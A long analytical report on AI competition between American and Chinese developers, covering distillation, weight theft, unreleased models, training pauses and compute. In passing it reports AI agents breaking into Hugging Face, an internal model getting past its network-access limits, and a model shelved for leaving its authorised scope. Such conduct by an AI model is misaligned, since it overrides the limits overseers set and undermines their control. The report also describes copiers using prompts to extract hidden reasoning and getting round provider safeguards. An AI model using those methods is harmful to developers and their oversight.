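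Large-scale copying almost certainly took place. Anthropic traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the Senate that there was "strong evidence" of distillation by Chinese companies. However, outsiders can't check the counts, and Anthropic has a stake in how people interpret them. It supports chip export controls and argues that distillation explains why followers have done so well despite those controls.

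### How much of the followers' ability came from copying

The agencies infer from the size and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development. But the scale of a campaign shows how much a company wanted the data, not how much the data improved its models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI industry.

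Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to tell how much of a model's ability comes from distillation and how much from its developer's own work. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build it, and the agencies later said that Moonshot had taken a significant amount of Fable data. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) objected that nobody had produced evidence, and some pointed to Kimi's technical innovations.

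Moonshot had little time to copy Fable before it announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Anthropic released Fable in June, switched it off on 12 June after the government's order, and restored it around the end of the month. Moonshot therefore had access for less than four weeks in all. That is long enough to collect samples and fine-tune a nearly finished model, but far too short to train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch. Moonshot could have distilled older Claude models for much longer.

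A model's writing style is weak evidence that it was deliberately distilled from another model. In 2025 Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI text, reported that its classifiers attributed about three quarters of R1's output to OpenAI. But ChatGPT's prose is common on the web, so a model can pick up the style without deliberate distillation. The 2023 experiments also showed that style is the easiest thing to copy.

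A controlled experiment would give better evidence by training two copies of a follower's base model with the same amount of computing power, one with the distilled data and one without it. Only the accused companies have the data to do this. DeepSeek's comparison on the 32-billion-parameter model comes closest. It showed a very large difference of about 26 percentage points, but there a small model was learning from a far larger one. DeepSeek also reported that R1-Zero, the early version of R1 that trained without worked examples, reached 71.0% on the same competition by reinforcement learning alone. A large follower can evidently learn a lot on its own, so copying probably benefits a flagship model less than it did the small model in that comparison.

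Distillation does not copy all of a model's abilities, even by the White House's account. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that when Kratsios raised the issue in April, he said foreign companies could not reproduce the full abilities of American models this way, and described the copies as similar but cheaper products. A similar product may be good enough for a company choosing a chatbot, but a country relying on its own AI to resist a stronger one would have more reason to worry about the abilities that were not copied.

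### What the leaders have done about it

The oldest defence against distillation is to hide the model's reasoning. OpenAI did this when it launched o1, and Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning. Copiers responded by writing prompts that get the model to reveal it. One developer tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, then ran a larger campaign using the few that had worked. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new accounts from altering the earlier parts of a conversation, which had been a common way to extract the reasoning.

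Leading developers also look for suspicious accounts. Signs include nonstop use and new subscriptions that reach their usage limits immediately, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Anthropic can demand proof of identity and ban users who don't provide it. But bans work slowly against resellers with thousands of accounts. When Anthropic closed one group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

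The agencies also suggest giving suspected copiers subtly altered answers or a weaker model without telling them. This could spoil the copiers' training data. The Next Web objects that a company would sometimes suspect an ordinary customer, who would then get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

Z.ai's experience shows that one company's safeguards can work but are not enough to prevent copying. Before it released GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills and gave up because Anthropic's restrictions spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. As long as several leading companies sell similar models, a follower can copy whichever is least protected. Competition among the leaders therefore helps keep followers close, and the leaders would have to coordinate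 to stop the copying.

There is little sign that these defences had lengthened the lag by the summer. DeepSeek matched o1 in about four months even though OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning. Anthropic announced stronger defences in February, and from May to July it saw more than nine times as many exchanges from Alibaba alone as it had previously reported in total. Better detection may explain part of that increase. GLM-5.3 still did well on hacking tests in August. The only report of a delay comes from Reuters' unnamed source, who partly blamed the defences for holding up GLM-5.5. Just Security calls the private defences insufficient and recommends that the government impose sanctions and trade restrictions as well. These might deter companies that do business in America more than companies that don't.

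### Stealing the weights

A thief who obtains a model's weights gets every ability the model has, including those its developer refuses to sell, without having to sample its outputs. The thief can remove the safeguards by further training. The thief can also see the model's exact probabilities and hidden reasoning, which makes it possible to use the model as a teacher in the more efficient form of distillation.

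Leading American developers don't publish the sizes of their models, but the weights of one as big as Kimi K3 would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. A connection of one gigabit per second could transfer that in a little over six hours. Since 2025, Anthropic has limited how quickly data can leave the systems that hold its models' weights, so that a theft would take longer and be easier to notice.

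Some of the best-known leaks have involved models that developers had already shared with outsiders. Meta gave approved researchers its first Llama model in February 2023, and the weights were on a public forum about a week later. In January 2024 someone at a Mistral customer with early access to a model leaked it. A leader that keeps its weights on its own servers is better protected, but spies have more reason to target it. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Chinese agents steal the leading company's model, which removes most of its lead overnight.

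Even then, the thief would match the leader only for a while. Like anyone who downloads an open model, it would still lack the data, methods and staff to build the next one. If the leader improved by 1.2 points a month and the thief made no progress, the thief would be more than seven points behind after six months. A stolen model that was good at AI research could help the thief keep up if it had enough computers.

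Stealing the leader's model would also do more to balance power between the owners of AIs than to help the AIs check one another. If the leader's AI had hostile goals, the stolen copy would have them too. A distilled student is more independent, although it may inherit some of its teacher's faults. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a student could acquire its teacher's preference for owls from training only on lists of numbers the teacher had generated. This worked when both models came from the same base model or very similar ones, but a rival company normally starts from a different one.

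### Testing whether withheld outputs lengthen the lag

If followers depend heavily on distillation, they should be further behind in abilities that leaders withhold than in those that leaders sell. Hacking is the closest example of a withheld ability. Public versions of the leading models refuse many hacking requests, and Anthropic keeps its strongest hacking models, the Mythos series, from the general public. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

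Existing estimates disagree on whether open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in hacking in October, and four months in general ability in May. But its general estimate was six months under a stricter rule, so the difference may come from the method. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall.

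A better comparison would track the same follower before and after the leaders stop selling access to an ability. Suppose the follower starts five months behind in both coding and hacking, and the leaders then stop selling access to hacking. A year later, the follower is six months behind in coding and ten in hacking. A shortage of chips should slow both, so the extra four months in hacking would be a fair first estimate of how much withholding access set the follower back. That estimate would be too high if hacking had become harder for everyone to improve.

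We could learn even more about how much distillation matters from the order of events. Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report. If open-weight models reach 57% only after some leader has sold a model that readily does such work, distillation probably matters a great deal. If one reaches it while every leader still withholds that level of skill, its developer must have discovered the necessary methods itself or stolen the weights.

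## Unreleased models and the true frontier

A lag measured from the day a company releases a model is accurate only if the company didn't have the same ability much earlier. Nearly all published lags depend on this assumption, because outsiders can rarely test a model before its release. For example, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased and gives it no score, so it can't count toward the measured frontier.

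### Correcting a lag for models held back

Call the time between building a model and releasing it the *hold*. Suppose a follower releases a model four months after the leader released an equally good one, so the measured lag is four months. If the leader had held its model for two months, it reached that level six months before the follower's release, and the true lag is six months. If the follower also held its model for one month, the true lag is five months. In general:

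true lag = measured lag + leader's hold − follower's hold

If every developer waited three months before each release, the published lags would be right.

In this formula, the leader's hold is how long it held back the older model that the follower has now matched. Models that the leader is holding back today affect the level gap instead. If the leader's best internal model is two months more advanced than its best public one, then at the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, its lead is about 2.3 points larger than the gap in public scores.

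Counting unreleased models can add months to the measured lag. If Z.ai releases GLM-5.5 in March 2027 and it only matches Claude Fable 5, the measured lag will be nine months. But Amodei says Anthropic had its first models of this class in February 2026, so the true lag could be as long as 13 months, minus any time Z.ai has GLM-5.5 before releasing it.

Outsiders know even less about how long trailing developers hold their models before releasing them. Moonshot promised to publish Kimi K3's weights within 11 days of announcing the model, but it didn't say how long it had been using the model before the announcement.

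### Known delays before release

Developers have revealed some cases in which they held back a trained model. OpenAI said that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. Amodei has said that Anthropic had an early Claude before ChatGPT came out and chose not to release it, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. In January 2025 he said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been trained nine to 12 months earlier. The February date for the Mythos class comes from a post on X, which Constantin (2026) describes in *I take responsibility*.

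Two more entries, internal Anthropic models codenamed Model 3 and Model 4, come from an outside investigation of the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the months in which they finished training. The blogger thezvi identifies the released Mythos 5.2 as a variant of Model 3 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards.

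| Model | Earliest known date | General release | Delay in weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Finished training in August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 28–32 |
| First Claude | Existed before 30 November 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 15 or more |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | In training between January and April 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 7–20 |
| o3 | OpenAI showed results on 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 17 or more |
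| Claude Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | Anthropic had the first version in February 2026 | Early June 2026 | 13–19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI discussed its risks on 7 August 2026 | From 3 September 2026 | 4 or more |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Model 3) | Finished training in August or September 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 6–14 |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | OpenAI claimed a result with it in September 2026 | None by 24 November 2026 | 8 or more |
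| GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests by 28 September 2026 | Planned for October 2026, then shelved | 5 or more |
| Model 4 | Finished training in September or October 2026 | Apparently none by 30 November 2026 | 4 or more |

The entries marked "or more" are lower bounds. For the first Claude, o3 and Astra, the delay is counted from a date when the model already existed, possibly for some time. The last three models had no known release, so their delays may still be growing. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the count stops at the end of October, by which time OpenAI had planned to release it. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

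OpenAI used the mathematics model to write the 722 manuscripts it published on 6 October. Seven weeks later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) still described the model as unreleased. The model may be more specialised than a general chatbot. If so, a general index would be a poor measure of its lead.

A released model isn't always the same as the internal one. OpenAI changed o3 between December and April, and the Fable 5 that customers got in June was a later model than the one Anthropic had in February. Changes before release can also weaken a model. According to thezvi, the early version of Model 3 that outside researchers tested was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. The release delay, even if measured exactly, would therefore miss some of the difference between what a company has and what it sells.

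A shelved model isn't necessarily evidence of a hidden lead either. Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026, promised it for June and then abandoned it, according to Business Standard's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model*. Google was having trouble competing with OpenAI and Anthropic at the time, so it may have decided the model wasn't good enough.

### Withholding a release and pausing training

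In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both withheld models and paused training. Withholding a model leaves the public frontier behind the true one, so followers look closer than they are. A pause in training actually narrows the gap, because followers keep working while the true frontier slows.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because an internal research model had got past the limits on its network access, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). The pauses add up to 25 days, but this is only a rough guide to how much lead OpenAI lost, because the first pause covered only part of its training and OpenAI also held up its largest planned run until 28 August.

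Anthropic has delayed the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because the top American companies are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over China seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is almost half the gap between the American companies, and between an eighth and a quarter of their lead over China.

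The closest thing to an estimate of how much Anthropic's pause will shorten its lead comes from Anthropic itself. A six-week delay may shorten the lead by less than six weeks, because staff can improve the training method while they wait. But the company is also moving people off capabilities work, which could slow it down after January as well. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others will follow.

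Amodei also said that by holding back the Mythos class, Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That was mainly a lead in what customers could buy. Anthropic could still use the model internally, so holding it back would have reduced its true lead only indirectly, for example through lost revenue. Amodei (2026) is clearer about this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, saying that the company has at times given up parts of its "commercial lead".

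Public scores will also be late to show the effects of a pause. Suppose the true lag is six months but the public lag is four, because the leader holds its models for two months before releasing them. The leader then pauses for six weeks while the follower keeps working, which reduces the true lag to four and a half months. The public lag may not change until the leader's next model comes out six weeks late. Observers will then conclude that the follower is catching up, though the leader may already be training at full speed again.

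Google didn't announce a similar pause. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses may therefore have helped their nearest American rival at least as much as they helped any Chinese company.

Anthropic's pause is probably real, though its exact length is uncertain. Before the announcement, Anthropic told investors in a filing on 26 October that it was delaying the work by "more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Some people still doubt that the pause means much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic also announced the delay 11 days after its shares started trading, and they rose by about 7% that day, although index funds also had to buy them.

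### Whether competition forces quick releases

If rivalry forced companies to release every model as soon as it was ready, they wouldn't hold models back long enough to matter. Dean W. Ball, a policy analyst quoted in Willison's *Quoting Dean W. Ball*, says every week of delay is expensive because a developer earns back much of a model's enormous training cost in the few months before competitors catch up.

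The known delays give this argument some support. The longest was GPT-4's, when OpenAI had few close competitors, and no completed delay since then is known to have lasted more than about 19 weeks. OpenAI released o3 three weeks after Google took the lead with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models for more than five weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. So competition seems to limit delays to a few months without eliminating them. A few months is still a lot when open-weight models lag by only four months on average, according to Epoch AI.

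These examples are not a random sample, because companies are more likely to talk about a delay if they want credit for caution, and nobody keeps a record of a model that came out two weeks after training. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are probably closer to ordinary releases than Mythos Preview was, but the dates for Sonnet are too vague to show what is normal.

Ball's argument also depends on a model earning more from customers than it is worth to its developer in-house. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects this to change. To release a model, a company has to build safeguards, work with cloud providers and lawyers, and train the model for tasks such as making slides, none of which helps it build the next model. If AI can do much of the research, that effort distracts the company from getting to superintelligence first. Patel also thinks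 companies may fear a public backlash each time a new release threatens more jobs.

More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff have discussed keeping future models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous and don't say how large the gap is. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician has used an unreleased research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years.

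Patel proposes that no company may use a model to build its successor until the model has been available to the public for at least 90 days. This would keep the public frontier closer to the true one during the kind of research that could widen a lead. It would also give followers three months to distill the new model before the leader could use it to build a better one. Patel partly accounts for this by suggesting that the public version could refuse to do advanced AI research.

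### What outsiders can see now

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has had the most access to unreleased models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report on catastrophic risks, and saw private information about how the companies used them. METR mainly wanted to know whether AI agents could start running without their developers' knowledge, not which company was ahead.

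METR later spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adding internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's recent pace from about 1.7 times its earlier pace to about 1.9. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump with Mythos.

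But readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish said Anthropic did so because the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. That concern is fair for methods, but much less so for dates and scores.

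METR could still disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are supposed to have about as much access as employees. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says companies are giving them less, partly to protect trade secrets.

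The law requires little public disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The act exempts these summaries from public-records requests. Because the summaries concern risk, they also need not include scores comparable across companies.

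The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model passes a threshold of training computation, or once the developer knows that it will. But the Act mainly covers models on the European market, and its preamble excludes models that a company uses only for its own internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. An American company could therefore argue that it does not have to notify the Commission about a model that only its own researchers use.

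*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, warned that a company could use internal AI to speed up its own research and gain disproportionate power without outsiders noticing. It recommended that companies share information about internal systems with governments and give selected outsiders some oversight. Diario TI reports that Amodei now proposes a law that would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. Regulators would learn about such models earlier, but the assessments would show the size of a lead only if they used common tests.

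### What disclosure would settle the matter

An evaluator such as METR could give every leading developer's best internal model the same private test every three months. It could publish each score, with the dates of first internal use and release, without describing how anyone trained a model. Rivals would still learn from a high score that such performance is possible, which can save them time, so the evaluator might wait three months before publishing. METR has already had access to internal models at four companies, so the main obstacle is probably getting permission to publish.

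To verify a pause, the evaluator would need to see how much computing power a company used for training each week. A drop in November and December would confirm that Anthropic had paused, while steady use would suggest that it had moved its computers to other training. The records would also show whether a company had made up for a pause by training more before or after it.

The evaluator would need the same dates from Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek to correct its estimate of the Chinese lag. With dates from American companies alone, it could add the time the leader held its model before release but not subtract the time the follower did, so the result would be an upper limit on the lag.

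## Equal benchmark scores and unequal power

A benchmark score describes one copy of a model working within a fixed budget. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, it gave them all the same token allowance on each coding and hacking test. That is a fair way to compare models, but it doesn't measure how many copies each developer can run. Two developers with identical scores on every test and no hidden models could still differ greatly in power.

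What a developer can do with its AI depends on the quality of the model, how many copies it can run at once, how fast each copy runs, and what the copies have access to. The indexes measure only quality. The number of copies equals the computing power available to run the model divided by the amount each copy needs, so a developer can run more copies by getting more chips or making the model more efficient. Speed depends largely on the type of chip and the size of the model, so buying ten times as many chips won't make each copy run ten times faster. Access covers accounts, company networks, laboratories and factories, as well as permission to use them.

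### Ten times the chips

Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do as many calculations per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Suppose two developers have the same model, and each agent needs one H100-equivalent. The larger developer can run a million agents and the smaller one 100,000. Both want to find and fix the security flaws in 10,000 widely used programs, and each program takes 100 agent-days. The larger developer finishes in one day and the smaller one in ten.

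The advantage shrinks if some of the work has to happen in sequence. If the smaller developer spends two of its ten days on steps that its agents can't divide among themselves, the larger developer also needs two days for those steps, plus 0.8 of a day for everything else. It finishes only 3.6 times as fast with ten times the chips.

The larger developer could instead make ten attempts at a problem while its rival makes one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

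1 − (1 − p)^k.

If one attempt has a 5% chance of success, ten attempts raise the chance to 40%. On CAISI's scale, where 400 points multiply the odds by ten, that increase equals about 440 points. GPT-5.5 led V4 Pro by 460 points, so in this idealised case ten times the chips would make up for nearly all of an eight-month lag.

Real attempts are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a problem will often misunderstand it again. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues had one of DeepSeek's older coding models try many times to fix bugs in real software. It solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result by any system at the time was 43%, so many attempts by a weaker model can beat one attempt by a stronger model. But the odds of success rose less than sevenfold, whereas 250 independent attempts at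 equally hard problems would have raised them at least 250-fold.

OpenAI's results for o1 show a similar pattern. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000. Two owners of the same model could therefore have scored 74% and 93% on the same exam. The higher score took about 1,000 times as much computing, a gain of roughly six percentage points for each tenfold increase.

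Extra attempts help only if someone can recognise the right one. Brown and colleagues could check each repair by running the software's tests. Hacking is similar because an attack either works or fails, so extra chips probably help more there than in judging whether another AI is lying. No amount of computing power helps much when the model lacks a necessary skill. On AISI's simulated network, GLM-5.2 used slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model to reach step 7, but it stalled after step 11.

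### Who has the chips

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which relies on customs records and includes the chips China makes itself. China's share is smaller when counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, while Google alone owned about 25%.

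The second estimate leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median to the million or so that Chinese companies owned openly gives about 1.7 million, which is roughly what OpenAI was using by itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for the five largest American developers:

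| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

These are outside estimates that no auditor has checked, and Epoch AI has not yet published matching ones for Chinese developers. The Chinese total also excludes chips rented abroad. The Federal Reserve (2026), in its analysis of Epoch AI's data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little is public. But even if the true Chinese total were twice as large, six developers sharing it equally would each have slightly less than SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five American developers.

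The order of the American companies may have changed since then. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending is growing fourfold a year while OpenAI's is growing threefold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a deal worth up to $15 billion a year in which Anthropic rents computing capacity from a competitor, xAI. The deal covers all of xAI's first Colossus data centre (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of the second. A single contract can therefore shift considerable power from one developer to another without changing either one's test scores.

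The largest data centres are American too. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first with 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 with 946 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. Microsoft plans to reach 2,263 megawatts at a site in Wisconsin in 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents, which is 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its computing capacity. Huawei's chips provide less computing capacity per megawatt, so comparing electricity supplies would make China look closer than it is.

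H100-equivalents are also an imperfect measure, because they count only calculations, while running agents also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The companies that get the newest chips first, which at present are mostly American, can therefore run more agents than their H100-equivalents suggest.

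### Spending, revenue and users

In April 2026, the largest American cloud and internet companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion that year, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Nobody seems to have published a comparable total for China. AESOP Academy (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says that ByteDance was considering spending up to $70 billion, against about $25 billion in 2025, and places the company in roughly the same tier as Meta and Microsoft. That comparison seems generous, since $70 billion is about a tenth of the American total and ByteDance can't freely buy Nvidia's best chips. The $700 billion and $70 billion figures are both plans, and some of the money will pay for capacity that won't open until later years.

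OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so their contracts matter more than their own construction. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years for up to five gigawatts of computing capacity.

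They can afford these contracts because they earn far more than their Chinese rivals. Evli's *Do Chinese AI models threaten Anthropic?* (2026), citing Bloomberg, puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion in July and OpenAI's at $40 billion in August. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in late September that OpenAI's figure had risen to nearly $70 billion. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

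These revenue figures are unaudited. Annualised revenue is usually one month's revenue multiplied by 12, so an unusually good month exaggerates what a company will earn. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* points out that when a customer buys through a cloud provider, OpenAI records only its own share while Anthropic records the full price. Anthropic's July lead over OpenAI may therefore have been smaller than it looked. Neither problem is large enough to explain a tenfold gap between the two countries.

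Revenue and computing power reinforce each other. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that computing was more than half of all costs at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, using press reports for Anthropic and stock-market listing documents for the other two. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND wrote that "compute advantage compounds into a broader economic advantage over time" (quoted in Hanso, 2025, *More than Meets the AI*). A follower that matches the leader's score but earns a tenth of its revenue will struggle to buy enough chips to run its model on the same scale.

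Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has around one billion users. Products accounted for roughly half of OpenAI's computing in 2025, but in an emergency a developer could switch some of the chips that serve users to other work. OpenAI's users also give it reach that a rival with an equal model would lack, since its AI already works inside their email, code and company records.

### How widely people use open-weight models

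To protect itself from a hostile AI, a hospital needs a good enough model and enough chips to look after its own systems, not the world's largest data centre. Open-weight models make this possible without any developer's permission. Plenty of chips exist outside the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that the five American developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

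That may not last. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with a fifth of the world's computing power, and they quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples. They would then have about 40% of the total after two and a half years and 80% within five.

Much of the evidence on who uses open models comes from the OpenRouter marketplace. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2025) found that even large price differences moved demand only weakly, with cost-sensitive users choosing open models and others staying with closed ones for their most important work. Open models have since gained a lot of ground. These are some estimates of their share, or of the Chinese share, of OpenRouter's tokens:

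| Date | What the estimate counts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Chinese models | About 20% | Evli, citing Bloomberg |
| April 2026 | Chinese developers among the nine largest | 52% | CodeSOTA |
| Late April 2026 | Major Chinese models | 36% | UK Investor Magazine |
| End of June 2026 | Chinese models | 48% | Evli, citing Bloomberg |
| 2026 | Open-weight models from any country | 69.1% | Tunguz |

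The two April figures differ by 16 percentage points. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) counts only the nine largest developers, which probably explains part of the difference. Tunguz leaves out tokens from models that OpenRouter doesn't name. But all the sources show that the share has grown quickly.

OpenRouter's customers are not typical, because they are mostly software developers who can change models with a line of code, while large companies often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider. UK Investor Magazine's *Chinese AI* estimates that services like OpenRouter handle less than 10% of the world's tokens, but gives no basis for the number. The venture firm a16z, which has invested in OpenRouter, reports in *State of AI* that OpenRouter processed just over a trillion tokens a day in late 2025, while OpenAI's own service for developers processed about 8.6 trillion.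 Free offers also distort the counts, as Dataconomy reports happened with MiniMax's M2.5.

Token shares also don't measure spending, because prices differ. CodeSOTA says that tokens from premium developers cost 10 to 30 times as much. If that held for all closed models, open models with 69% of tokens would receive only 7–18% of spending. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) reports that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60% as cheap Chinese models spread.

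Evidence from outside OpenRouter points the same way. Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026. SemiAnalysis notes that this was twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March, although OpenAI's volume had probably grown by August. The company survey cited by Bloomberg Opinion also showed open models gaining, but it was small. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland, mentions that Siemens and other European firms are experimenting with Chinese open models, but this doesn't show that they rely on them. Downloads are even weaker evidence, because many people who download a model never put it to use. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025.

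### Similar results for less money

More efficient models could offset a shortage of chips. If a follower's model needs a tenth of the computing power that the leader's model needs for the same work, the follower can run as many agents as a leader with ten times the chips.

AISI compared what two models cost to run on the hacking tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The gap was much larger between Claude Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at $0.28. A defender using V4 Pro could therefore do more than four times as much of this work as an attacker who used Opus 4.5 and had ten times the money.

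This is the best evidence for the optimistic side, but it covers only tasks that both models always solve, which are bound to be among the easier ones. It also compares advertised prices, which exaggerate how much more computing power the closed models need, because a leading developer pays less to run its own model than its customers pay to use it.

The leading developers also have cheap models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 on CAISI's scale, and V4 Pro scored 800. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with its cost ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. Earlier, in September 2025, NIST had found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model at similar performance. So V4 Pro's large saving over Opus 4.5 comes partly from comparing it with an expensive flagship.

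A leader can also download any open-weight model and run it on its own, larger stock of chips. The savings in published models therefore do little to help their developers catch up. They do more for hospitals, small companies and governments, which could not otherwise afford enough agents to defend themselves.

### The means to act

Premise 1 of the optimistic argument requires AI systems of comparable power, which takes more than equal benchmark scores. How much more a rival needs depends on how it would restrain a hostile AI.

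Defending one's own systems requires the least model capability. A company already has its own source code, its logs and the authority to change both, whereas an attacker has to break in to get them. Hugging Face had these advantages when it used GLM-5.2 against OpenAI's agents, and they may have mattered more than the quality of the model.

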